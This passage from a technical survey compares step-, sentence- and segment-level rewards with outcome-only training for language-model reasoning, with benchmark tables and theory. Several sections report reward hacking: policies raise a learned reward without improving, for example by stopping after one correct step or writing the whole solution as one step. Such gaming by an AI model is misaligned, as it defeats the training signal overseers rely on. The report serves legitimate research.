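At the team's setting of γ = 0.5, however, no step can weigh more than about 1.65 times as much as another in the same solution. Suppose the reward model scores the five steps of Mia's flawed solution 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. The two correct steps each get a weight of 0.16, and the wrong subtraction gets 0.21. This restores most of the penalty on correct steps that Step-DPO had removed.

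The reward model doesn't need step judgements because it learns from final answers, like the outcome reward model of Uesato and colleagues. Rollout estimates would have given more precise labels, but they changed accuracy by only about a point and required much more computation.

| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
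| Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, fine-tuned | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2-7B, fine-tuned | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

These MATH scores confirm that Step-DPO's gains are modest. For the last two models, Xu and colleagues tested the versions that Lai and colleagues had released and reproduced the original gains of 1.2 and 1.0 points.

Full-Step-DPO clearly beats Step-DPO only in the first two rows, by 1.6 and 3.2 points; in the others it leads by 0.3 and 0.5. In those first two rows, Step-DPO trained on the released step pairs, which other models had written. The disadvantage of training on another model's steps could explain much of the difference.

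The DPO column is hard to interpret. Lai and colleagues measured 55.0% after DPO on the same Qwen2-7B model that fell to 20.0% here. The fall means that training damaged the model. Xu and colleagues used up to 16 pairs per problem and a β of 0.05, which ties the policy only loosely to the reference model. The weights in Full-Step-DPO add up to 1 for each solution, which makes the updates much smaller than in plain DPO. The smaller updates alone might have prevented the damage, whichever steps got the most weight.

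### Choosing which step to branch from

*GPO* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts each comparison at the step that most improves the model's chance of success, which may be a better place than the first wrong step. It estimates this chance after every step, using four completions each time. The change from one step to the next is the step's advantage, and the step with the highest advantage is the "critical step". The model then continues from the critical step to produce one right and one wrong solution, which form a pair for DPO.

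Suppose the model solves Mia's problem in six of eight attempts from the start. When it continues from the flawed solution, it succeeds in seven of eight attempts after step 1, seven after step 2, two after step 3, and none after step 4 or step 5. Step 1 has the highest advantage, so GPO would branch after step 1. Step-DPO would branch just before step 3, which contains the mistake.

Yu and colleagues tested GPO on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from its larger R1 model. The scores are averages of three training runs:

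| Test | Before | DPO | GPO with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 problems | 71.6% | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 86.1% | 88.5% |
| BIG-Bench Hard, general reasoning | 60.0% | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| MMLU-Pro, questions from many subjects | 38.8% | 48.3% | 51.9% |
| AIME 2024, 30 competition problems | 13.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

GPO also improved on DPO in the other two tests, and it improved results with four other training algorithms. With PPO, branching from the critical step gave about 88% on MATH, compared with 79.9% from a random step and 79.6% without branching, so the choice of step mattered much more than branching itself. Estimating the advantages made data preparation take about 1.8 times as long.

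But the starting scores are surprisingly low. *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling* (Xiong, Payani and Fekri, 2026) lists DeepSeek's official MATH score for this model as 92.8%, which is higher than the GPO-trained model's score. Yu and colleagues always took the model's most probable next token, while the official test sampled tokens at random, which reduces repetition. Some of the gain may therefore come from recovering ability the model already had.

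Yu and colleagues also prove that DPO on pairs of next steps has the same best solution as a weighted form of imitation if the reference model writes both steps after the same beginning and the advantage determines which is preferred. In this form of imitation, the policy learns to copy the reference model's steps but gives more weight to those with a higher advantage. Each step's weight is exp(advantage/β). With β = 0.5, a step that raises the chance of success by 50 percentage points counts about seven times as much as one that lowers it by 50.

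The theorem helps explain how step comparisons can teach a policy which steps improve its chances of success, without a reward model. It holds exactly only if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which a slightly better step sometimes loses. In Step-DPO's data, the correct step always wins, so training can change the policy more than the theorem's weights imply. The theorem also covers only comparisons of single steps, while GPO compares everything after the branching point.

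### When the whole approach is wrong

Both options in a step pair continue the same partial solution, so the pair can't teach the model that a different approach would have been better from the start. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) train the choice of approach separately. They prompt a model to solve each problem in eight ways, such as working backwards, and a language model scores each solution from 0 to 1. A sound solution with one arithmetic slip gets about 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one about 0.2.

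Mohsin and colleagues first train a model to prefer the best approach over each of the others, then to prefer better solutions over worse ones that use the same approach. Across seven models, accuracy in choosing an approach rose from 35–46% to 68–78%. They report that combining their method with step-level supervision improves results further, because the two fix different kinds of failure.

### Steps in long reasoning traces

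Step-DPO was designed for short solutions with numbered steps. Reasoning models write traces of thousands of tokens, in which they try ideas, check them and backtrack. In one trace that Xiong and colleagues show, a model looks for the smallest multiple of 30 written only with the digits 0 and 2. It finds the right answer, 2220, early on and then repeatedly rechecks the same few numbers. It once calls 2220 a three-digit number and corrects itself in the next sentence. A judge looking for the first wrong step would have to decide whether such a slip counts as an error and where the step containing it begins.

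One simple way to divide a reasoning trace into steps is to split it at line breaks. Yu and colleagues do this, and group several pieces into one step when the trace is long. On a set of hard problems with long contexts, GPO with this grouping scored 36.0%, seven percentage points higher than DPO.

Xiong and colleagues instead train the model to mark its own steps. They collected about 80,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and had DeepSeek-V3 divide them into steps and write a short description of each step's purpose. The trained model alternates between a small add-on module, which writes the next description, and the main model, which carries out the step.

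Step-DPO trains both levels, using pairs of alternative descriptions and pairs of alternative steps. The team estimates the chance of success after each alternative from eight completions, rather than having a judge look for errors, and prefers the one with the higher chance, provided it is about 1.5 times as high. In plain counts, three successes against two would be enough, so some of the preferences are probably due to luck. Training runs for four rounds with about 3,000 problems each, and the current model writes new alternatives in every round so that the pairs reflect its current mistakes.

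Step-DPO without the second level served as a baseline, along with DPO and GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that here rewards only right final answers. The scores are averages over tests of mathematics, science and logic:

| Starting model | DPO | Step-DPO | GRPO | Two-level Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 48.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 53.4% | 60.3% | 59.9% | 66.2% |
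| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 59.1% | 60.0% | 66.1% |

Step-DPO beat DPO by 6 to 8 points, a much larger margin than Lai and colleagues found on short solutions. The margin may be larger because a long trace with a wrong answer contains more sound reasoning for DPO to penalise. Both methods used the same problems, but Step-DPO could take pairs from four places in each solution and needed extra completions to label them.

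The second level helped more when the training used step pairs. With Llama-3.1-8B, it added 3.7 points to DPO and 7.0 to Step-DPO.

Step-DPO and GRPO scored within a point of each other for all three models, even though GRPO used no step judgements. Memory limits also put GRPO at a disadvantage by restricting its training answers to 4,096 tokens, half the limit for Step-DPO.

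## Sentence scores learned from answer-level pairs

Answer-level pairs, which record only that one whole answer was better than another, are far more plentiful than sentence or step labels, so some teams have used these pairs alone to train reward models that score single sentences. One public collection of answer-level pairs, preference-700K, merges several existing datasets.

### The change in a running score

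Qiu, Li and colleagues took this approach in *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference*. They cut each answer into sentences with a small segmentation model, because a full stop can also be a decimal point or part of a line of code. The reward model reads the answer from left to right and produces a running score at the end of each sentence. If $R_i$ is the running score after sentence $i$, and $R_0$ is the score of the prompt alone, the sentence's own score is the change

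$$d_i = R_i - R_{i-1}$$

Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment also rewarded changes of this kind, but an existing detector supplied the running scores. Here the reward model has to learn them from pairs of whole answers, so the Bradley–Terry loss uses a weighted sum of the sentence scores:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, d_i$$

The obvious choice is to give every sentence the same weight $w$, but then the sum collapses:

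$$w(R_1 - R_0) + w(R_2 - R_1) + \dots + w(R_n - R_{n-1}) = w(R_n - R_0)$$

The running scores in the middle cancel because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. $R_0$ depends only on the prompt, so it also cancels in the loss, leaving an ordinary answer-level reward model.

Here are two sets of running scores for a three-sentence answer about penicillin:

| Sentence | Running score, set 1 | Sentence score, set 1 | Running score, set 2 | Sentence score, set 2 |
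|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.2 | | 0.2 | |
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928. | 1.0 | +0.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| He purified the drug himself within a year. | 0.4 | −0.6 | 3.0 | +2.0 |
| He shared the 1945 Nobel Prize in medicine. | 1.4 | +1.0 | 1.4 | −1.6 |

Set 1 penalises the false second sentence, and set 2 rewards it. When every sentence has a weight of 1, both sets add up to 1.2, so training can't distinguish between them.

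Qiu and colleagues avoid the collapse by letting the model learn the weights. The model compares a vector for the whole answer with a vector for the text up to the end of each sentence, and gives more weight to a sentence when the two match closely. With weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, set 1 gives 0.48 and set 2 gives −0.04, so the loss now depends on the score in the middle. Rearranging the sum shows how:

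$$r(x,y) = w_n R_n - w_1 R_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} (w_i - w_{i+1})\,R_i$$

A running score in the middle of the answer affects the total only if the weights on either side of it differ. If the weights rise through the answer, a high early running score lowers the total. The learned weights make the middle scores affect the fit, but they don't ensure that a false sentence gets a low score.

### Better at choosing answers

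The team trained Llama-3.1-8B as a sentence-level reward model on UltraFeedback's pairs. On RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning, it picked the better answer 2.7 percentage points more often than an answer-level model trained on the same pairs. It did particularly well on reasoning, where it beat both the answer-level model and a token-level model by more than 4 points.

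The team then used the reward models to train 3-billion-parameter policies with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies' answers to 805 AlpacaEval prompts. The table shows how often the policy trained on sentence rewards won. The last column adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Opponent | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 79.1% | 62.0% |
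| Answer-level reward model, one reward per answer | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Token-level reward model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Sentence-level reward model, one reward per answer | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Answer-level reward model, rewards per sentence | 76.5% | 59.5% |

The advantage over ordinary answer-level training nearly disappears after the length adjustment. A rate of 51.4% on 805 prompts could easily be due to chance.

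Both policies in the fourth row used the same reward model, whose sentence rewards add up to the answer's score. They differed only in when the reward was given, and rewards at the ends of sentences did somewhat better. The policy in the last row used changes in an answer-level reward model's score as sentence rewards, and it did almost as badly as the policy without any reinforcement learning.

*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024) helps explain the failure by proving that a Bradley–Terry reward model trained only on full answers may give arbitrary scores to partial ones. Such a model is never trained to score an answer that stops after two sentences, so the change in score when the third sentence is added may mean little.

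The team's variations raise doubts about which parts of the design matter. The full method uses a special token to mark the end of each sentence for the reward model. Without that token, the method won 54.9% of comparisons against answer-level training. A simpler version, also without the token, averaged the running scores instead of using their differences and learned weights, and it won 57.6%. After the length adjustment, the order reversed, with the simpler version winning 49.8% and the other 52.2%.

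### Units shorter than a sentence

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that the best unit to score is longer than a token and shorter than a sentence. They start a new segment wherever the language model is very unsure of the next token, since words inside a phrase are usually easier to predict than the word that begins one. The settings that worked well produced segments averaging about three to seven words.

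Their reward model scores each segment directly, and the answer's score is the average. Because these scores are separate outputs and not differences, equal weights don't make them cancel. The team trained the reward models on preference-700K and then used PPO to train Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters:

| Unit of reward | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Average length in characters | Arena-Hard |
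|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 | 25.1% |
| Whole answer | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 | 31.3% |
| Sentence | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 | 32.8% |
| Segment | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 | 34.0% |
| Token | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 | 27.2% |

Sentence rewards raised the raw win rate by nearly 4 points over whole-answer rewards, but the answers were 21% longer, and the length-controlled win rate fell by 1.5 points. This fits the AlpacaEval results of Qiu and colleagues, where sentence rewards also looked much better before the length adjustment. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, Yin and colleagues also split text at commas, colons and semicolons, so many of their "sentences" are closer to the sub-sentences of QA-Feedback.

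Segment rewards did best on every measure of quality. They also beat whole-answer and token rewards when the team started from two other models, although their length-controlled lead over token rewards was only 1.3 points with Llama-3-8B. The team did not test sentence rewards on those models.

How the team scaled the rewards mattered more than the unit of text it scored. PPO works poorly if rewards vary too much in size, and typical segment scores differ between the beginning and end of an answer. The team therefore adjusted each score by the mean and spread expected at its position. With one mean and spread for all positions, the length-controlled win rate fell from 31.1% to 17.3%, below the untrained model. The team also divided each segment's reward evenly among its tokens. Placing it all on one token gave a win rate of 26.0%, lower than with whole-answer rewards. A poor result for any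 unit may therefore reflect poor scaling.

Like Qiu and colleagues, the team tried using one unit for the reward model and another for the policy:

| Reward model | Rewards to the policy | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | Whole answer | 27.1% | 2,164 |
| Segment | Whole answer | 27.2% | 2,079 |
| Segment | Segment | 31.1% | 2,257 |
| Whole answer | Segment | 14.4% | 691 |

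Scoring segments with an answer-level reward model failed again, leaving the policy worse than before training and its answers less than half as long. When the policy received one reward per answer, the segment-level reward model did no better than the answer-level one. Rewarding individual segments therefore helped only when the reward model had learned to score segments.

### Many divisions fit the same pairs

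Rewards for parts of an answer can be useful even if they don't judge those parts correctly. In Yin and colleagues' method, for example, the model could score every segment except the last as zero. Because the last score depends on the whole text, the model could use it to rate the entire answer and fit the pairs just as well.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this ambiguity in general. They show that several reward functions can fit comparisons of whole sequences equally well, even with unlimited data. One source of ambiguity is potential shaping. Assign any number $\Phi_i$ to the text up to the end of sentence $i$, with $\Phi_n = 0$ at the end of the answer, and change the sentence scores to

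$$d_i' = d_i + \Phi_i - \Phi_{i-1}$$

The added terms cancel in the same way as the running scores, leaving only $-\Phi_0$, which is the same for both answers to a prompt. In the penicillin example, setting $\Phi_2 = 2.6$ and the rest to zero turns set 1 into set 2. This raises the false sentence's score from −0.6 to +2.0 without affecting any comparison of whole answers.

Potential shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal, so in theory training on either set of rewards should produce the same policy. In practice, training stops long before it reaches an optimal policy, and how the reward is divided among sentences affects how quickly the policy improves. With equal weights, the reward still to come at the start of sentence $i$ is $R_n - R_{i-1}$, the final score minus the running score so far. If the running score is a good forecast of the final score, this difference shows whether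 the rest of the answer turned out better or worse than expected. PPO uses its value model for a similar comparison. Sentence rewards can therefore help a policy learn faster even if they can't be used to find false sentences.

In these reward models, a sentence's score depends on everything before it as well as its own words, so the same sentence can get a different score in every answer. This makes the scores much more ambiguous than if they depended only on the sentence's own words. A sentence would then have the same score in every answer, preferred or rejected, and enough varied pairs would largely determine that score. The models may still learn sensible scores, because neural networks tend to treat similar sentences alike, but the pairs alone don't guarantee this.

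An added assumption can settle what a partial answer's score means. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores a partial answer by the best full answer that could follow it. Under this rule, a sentence can never have a positive score, because writing it only narrows the possible endings. A false sentence would lower the score if every full answer that includes it is worse than the best one without it. *A Critical Look* considers a simpler assumption, that the beginning of a preferred answer is also better than the beginning of the rejected one. This would count the first four sentences of Answer A as good, including the false one about purification.

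### Dividing a fixed reward

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps an ordinary answer-level reward model and divides its score first among sentences, then among the tokens in each sentence. To estimate how much a sentence matters, the method deletes one word from it, rescores the whole answer and records the change. It does this up to three times per sentence. A formula from bargaining theory turns the results into nonnegative shares that add up to 1. A small network, trained along with the policy, then divides each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits that stop a few tokens from dominating.

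The reward model always scores the whole answer except one word, so the method avoids having to score partial answers. But removing a word can make a sentence ungrammatical, so the change in score may partly reflect bad grammar.

The shares also prevent the method from rewarding a true sentence and penalising a false one in the same answer, which Fine-Grained RLHF can do. If the three-sentence answer scores 1.2 and the shares are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the sentences receive 0.60, 0.12 and 0.48. The false second sentence gets the least credit, but training still makes it more likely. If an answer's score is negative, every sentence gets a penalty, including the true ones.

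With Gemma-2-9B as the policy, GPT-4o-mini preferred the answers from S2T-RLHF in 53% of comparisons and those from ordinary training in 36.5%. S2T-RLHF led by about as much (54.5% to 35.4%) over a version that divided the reward among sentences but not among tokens, so dividing it among sentences alone may have added little. With a reward model as the judge, S2T-RLHF's lead over that version was much smaller, at 49.5% to 44.6%.

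In the most informative test, equal shares replaced the estimated sentence shares, and the win rate against ordinary training was 51.4%, compared with 53.3% for the full method in the same set of tests. Most of the gain therefore did not depend on knowing which sentences were better. Estimating the shares was also the main reason each training step took 81.5% longer than in ordinary training.

The team mainly wanted to make training steadier. In the first 1,000 steps, the average jump in the training objective fell from 0.0113 to 0.0010, but this evidence is weak because the reported spreads, 0.034 and 0.013, are larger than the averages. The team expects the method to work less well for mathematical proofs and code, because their steps depend closely on one another.

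### No check against human labels

None of these three papers compares its scores with human labels on sentences or segments. Qiu and colleagues show one example, in which a student is thinking of dropping out of college. Their model gives high scores to two sentences of practical advice and a low score to a complaint that school is dull. Yin and colleagues show that their model gives low scores to repeated sentences in an answer about earthquakes. The evidence for S2T-RLHF is win rates and measures of training stability.

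Two answers printed in the first of these papers show why examples aren't enough. Asked about odd Christmas traditions, the policy trained on token rewards and the policy trained on sentence rewards both wrote the same sentence, saying that adults in England fill their own stockings. The paper marks the sentence as false in the token-reward policy's answer but leaves it unmarked in the other answer, which it praises for accuracy.

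*T-REG* (2024) learns token-level rewards but shows only examples of them, citing the lack of a benchmark as a reason. For sentences and steps, QA-Feedback and ProcessBench already have suitable human labels, and Uesato and colleagues checked their outcome reward model against such labels in 2022. Comparing the learned scores with the labels in QA-Feedback would show whether the scores can substitute for factuality labels. A low match wouldn't prove that the scores are wrong, since general preferences also depend on tone and usefulness.

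### Preferences in the first 40% of an answer

The part of an answer that predicts a preference may not be the part that caused it. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut off both answers in every pair after a certain share of their tokens and trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model on what was left. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench:

| Training pairs | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 25% |
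|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.9% | 75.9% | 76.4% | 69.9% |
| RLHFlow | 66.0% | 72.2% | 69.7% | 55.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.9% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 63.6% |

Training on the first 40% of each answer matched or beat training on full answers for two of the datasets and did 2 points worse on UltraFeedback. On the Skywork pairs, individual categories changed much more than the total. Accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%, while accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%. DPO gave a similar overall result. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.9% on AlpacaEval 2 with either full answers or the first 40%, up from 21.5% before training. Training on the first 25% gave no improvement.

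The beginning of an answer is sometimes enough to determine whether it is better than another. For example, an answer to whether 9.11 or 9.9 is bigger usually gives its verdict in the first sentence. In other cases, the beginning may only show which answer came from the better model. Of the separate reward models trained for each aspect of UltraFeedback, the one for truthfulness was right on 85% of test pairs with full answers and 81% with only the first fifth. So short an extract can contain few false statements, so the model probably relies partly on general signs of quality.

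This makes it harder to interpret sentence scores learned from such pairs. In the penicillin example, B's wrong year appears in the first 40% of its answer, but A's false claim about purification appears after the first 40% of its own. A reward model could learn to prefer A from the opening alone, without learning that A's later claim is false. Its running score would then change most in the first two sentences, wherever the other errors were.

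### Down to single tokens

Some methods from 2026 score individual tokens. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) learn token preferences from answer-level pairs by assuming that each token of the preferred answer is better than the token at the same position in the rejected one. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses gradients to divide a process reward model's scores among tokens. Finer rewards can also hurt performance. In *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), five ways of rewarding tokens reached 24.2% to 33.9% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 64.2% for training on final answers alone.

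## Training on final answers alone

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained a strong reasoning model, R1-Zero, without any labels on its reasoning steps. The rewards came from fixed rules. One program compared each final answer with an answer key or ran code against test cases, and another checked that the model had put its reasoning and answer between the right markers. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and reached 86.7% with majority voting among 16 solutions.

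The training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of solutions to each question and compares their rewards. Solution $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

DeepSeek used groups of $G = 16$. Suppose four of 16 attempts at the problem about Mia's pens reach the right answer, $90. Leaving the format reward aside, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right solution gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token in a solution shares its advantage, so training also makes the correct steps of a wrong solution less likely, as DPO does with whole answers. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, the question has no effect on the model.

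DeepSeek made up for such coarse feedback by training on many more solutions. It trained for 10,400 steps of 512 solutions each, or about 5.3 million in total, roughly 70 times as many as people labelled for PRM800K.

### Why DeepSeek avoided learned rewards

DeepSeek says it did not use process reward models in reasoning tasks because policies learned to exploit reward models during large-scale training, and retraining the reward models in response would have required more computation and complicated the process. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, adds from DeepSeek's account of its failed experiments that it is hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.

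The first two reasons apply equally to outcome reward models, which DeepSeek also avoided for reasoning. R1-Zero therefore supports using exact checks instead of learned rewards more strongly than it supports rewarding whole solutions instead of steps.

DeepSeek used answer-level data where no exact check existed. For the later R1 model, it trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers judged by its DeepSeek-V3 model, and a safety model on 106,000 answers labelled safe or unsafe. It used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training stage, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

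Rewarding only final answers also left R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read, with English and Chinese mixed. For R1, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for keeping to one language, though that reward slightly lowered performance. R1-Zero's AIME score is based only on final answers, so it doesn't show how often faulty reasoning led to a right answer.

### How policies exploit step rewards

Later experiments support DeepSeek's concern. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the share of completed tasks peaked and then fell.

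In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, after about 100 rounds of training on step rewards, Qwen2.5-7B answered |2n − 7| = 3 by correctly stating that there are two cases to consider, and then stopped. Its only step was correct, and stopping early doesn't count as a wrong step. QA-Feedback had a similar problem with missing information. With a different reward model, the policy instead put the entire solution into one long step.

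In *Stop Summation* (2025), the policy also learned to write one very long step, this time because the training formula penalised solutions with more steps. Adding a reward for the right final answer helped, but training still collapsed when the team doubled the weight of the step rewards. Research has continued to combine step-level and final-answer feedback. *VeriGate* (2026), for example, adds step-level signals to GRPO while trying to keep the reliability of the final-answer check.

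### How much data final answers require

Exact checks may be harder to exploit, but they could still need far more data than step rewards. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the difference in data is limited under certain conditions.

They consider solutions of $H$ steps, each with its own reward. Process supervision records every reward, while outcome supervision records only the total, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. From $n$ recorded totals, a learner fits a function $\hat r$ that assigns a reward to each step, choosing the one whose sums best match the totals. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy $\pi$ then satisfies

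$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a}\frac{d^{\pi}_h(s,a)}{d^{\text{data}}_h(s,a)}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the policy's true average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average total under the fitted rewards. $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and ≲ omits a constant. The coverage ratio $C(\pi)$ compares how often action $a$ occurs in state $s$ at step $h$ under the policy and in the data. A state is everything about the solution so far that affects what comes next.

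Suppose each of ten steps offers two options, and both lead to the same next state. The data come from choosing at random, and a new policy always takes the better option. The policy takes each better option twice as often as it appears in the data, so $C$ is 2, but it produces its full sequence of ten choices 1,024 times as often. Many earlier guarantees for outcome supervision depended on the ratio for whole sequences, while guarantees for step rewards depend on the ratio for single steps. Jia and colleagues show that the single-step ratio is enough for both. Using totals instead of step rewards increases the amount of data needed by at most a power of $H$. For a fixed error, the bound on $n$ grows with $H^3$, so doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by eight.

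The main difficulty in the proof is that errors can cancel. If $\hat r$ is 0.3 too high at step 2 and 0.3 too low at step 7, the total is right, but a policy that takes only the first step would get a wrong score. Any beginning that reaches a state can continue with any ending from that state. If the error accumulated before the state varied a lot between beginnings, some combinations would have wrong totals, and the fit would be poor. At states that are common in the data, this error must therefore be nearly the same for every beginning, and the endings must nearly cancel it. States where this fails are rare in the data, and they are at most $C$ times as common under the new policy.

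The fitted rewards can still be wrong about individual steps, for the same reason that answer-level pairs don't determine sentence scores. The theorem guarantees only that the rewards predict a policy's average total reward, so they may not show which step is faulty.

Jia and colleagues extend the result to answer-level preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model, whether the learner trains a reward model or uses DPO. The error bound gains a factor of $Ve^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible total rewards. This factor is about 7 for $V = 1$ and 1,210 for $V = 3$. When one answer is much better than the other, nearly everyone prefers it, so another comparison gives little information about how much better it is.

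Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, find a related effect when people give a thumbs up or down to each part of a sequence. If a sequence of $H$ steps is divided into $m$ equal parts, the main factor in their bound on lost reward is $e^{Hr_{\max}/2m}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. When $Hr_{\max} = 10$, this factor is 148 for one judgement of the whole sequence and 2.7 for five judgements of parts. Dividing the sequence hardly helps when the feedback is instead a numerical score that adds up the step rewards.

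### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem is about the number of examples needed, not the amount of computation, and it leaves out constant factors. Its $H^3$ also matters in practice, because it equals a million for a 100-step solution. If the data never include a step that a good solution needs, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee no longer holds. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem by collecting new solutions from the current policy, but some of those solutions have to be correct. R1-Zero started at 15.6% on AIME, so it had some right answers to learn from.

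The coverage condition is especially hard to meet with language models. When a model writes token by token, its state is the whole text so far, so two solutions that have diverged never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the single-step ratio then becomes the whole-sequence ratio, which would raise $C$ from 2 to 1,024 in the ten-step example. Guarantees for step rewards depend on the same ratio, so step rewards still have no advantage under the theorem, but both kinds of guarantee are then weak.

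The theorem also defines step rewards as parts of the total reward. A human label marking a step as wrong doesn't change that total, since a solution with a trace error still gets full marks for its final answer.

Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study learners that collect their own data. They give an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone when coverage is good. They also construct a two-step problem, with a reward that depends on $d$ features, where the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with $d$ when learning from outcomes but only as about $d^2$ when learning from step rewards.

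Jia and colleagues' analysis is also relevant to rollout estimates. They prove that rewarding each step by its advantage, the change it makes to the chance of success, preserves the best policy. Rewarding it by the chance of success itself can favour a worse one. For example, an extra step that leaves the chance at 0.875 would add 0.875 to the total reward, although its advantage is zero.

### When final answers stop revealing faulty steps

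In *The Critical Horizon*, Emadi (2026) calculates how many final results are needed to tell whether a particular step is sound or faulty. Emadi treats solutions with the same mathematical content as the same state, whatever their wording, and measures the difference between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ by the χ² divergence, the sum of $(P-Q)^2/Q$ over all states.

Let $\Delta^2$ be the divergence between the states that follow a sound step $t$ and those that follow a faulty one. Let $\eta$, which is less than 1, be the largest share of any divergence that can survive one more step. For example, if a solution is either on track or off track, and each step has a 5% chance of switching it from one to the other, $\eta$ is 0.81. If $P_R$ and $Q_R$ are the resulting distributions of right and wrong final answers, then

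$$\chi^2(P_R \,\|\, Q_R) \le \eta^{H-t}\Delta^2, \qquad n \ge \frac{(1-\varepsilon)^2}{\eta^{H-t}\Delta^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of final results needed to keep the sum of the false-alarm rate and the miss rate at or below $\varepsilon$. The table uses $\Delta^2 = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

| Steps after the one in question | Results needed, η = 0.9 | Results needed, η = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
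| 10 | 23 | 287 |
| 50 | 1,600 | 450 million |
| 100 | 305,000 | 25 quadrillion |

The critical horizon is the greatest distance at which a given number of results could still be enough. With a million results, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 and 32 for η = 0.7. This limit is consistent with Jia and colleagues' theorem because the coverage ratio in Emadi's setting grows exponentially with the number of steps.

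Labelling every step may be unnecessary even in long solutions. With one label at the midpoint of a 100-step solution, no step is more than 50 steps from the next label or the final answer. When η = 0.9, this lowers the minimum number of results needed for the earliest steps from 305,000 to 1,600. Emadi proves that spacing labels evenly is best when every step has the same η.

Solutions sampled for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, so each additional one reduces random error less than an independent solution would. In Emadi's experiment on GSM8K, 16 solutions to one problem reduced random error only as much as 2.2 independent ones would.

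The bound's practical importance is uncertain. Emadi confirmed the decay only on artificial ten-state processes with a known η, not on a language model's reasoning. The bound's importance also depends on the cause of the decay. If later steps usually repair a mistake, it is hard to detect from final answers but also does little harm to accuracy. If later steps often introduce fatal mistakes of their own, an early mistake can be both serious and hard to detect. For example, if each of 50 later steps has a 5% chance of a fatal mistake, a sound early step leads to a right answer only 8% of the time, compared with 0% for a fatally flawed one.

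The bound also applies only to tests that use final results alone. A model that reads the solution can detect the error in 60 − 15 = 35, however many steps follow it.

### Learning to check steps by judging outcomes

The verifier that Fan and colleagues trained in 2026 reads the solution and writes out its checks. Training rewards only its judgement of the final answer, but the verifier also learned to find wrong steps. Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model had learned to do this too, to a lesser extent.

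Fan and colleagues derive a condition for this to happen. Let $Z$ be the written checks, $Y$ the true step labels, $D$ whether the final answer is right, and $R$ the model's internal representation of the solution before it writes anything. If $P_e$ is the verifier's error rate on final answers, then

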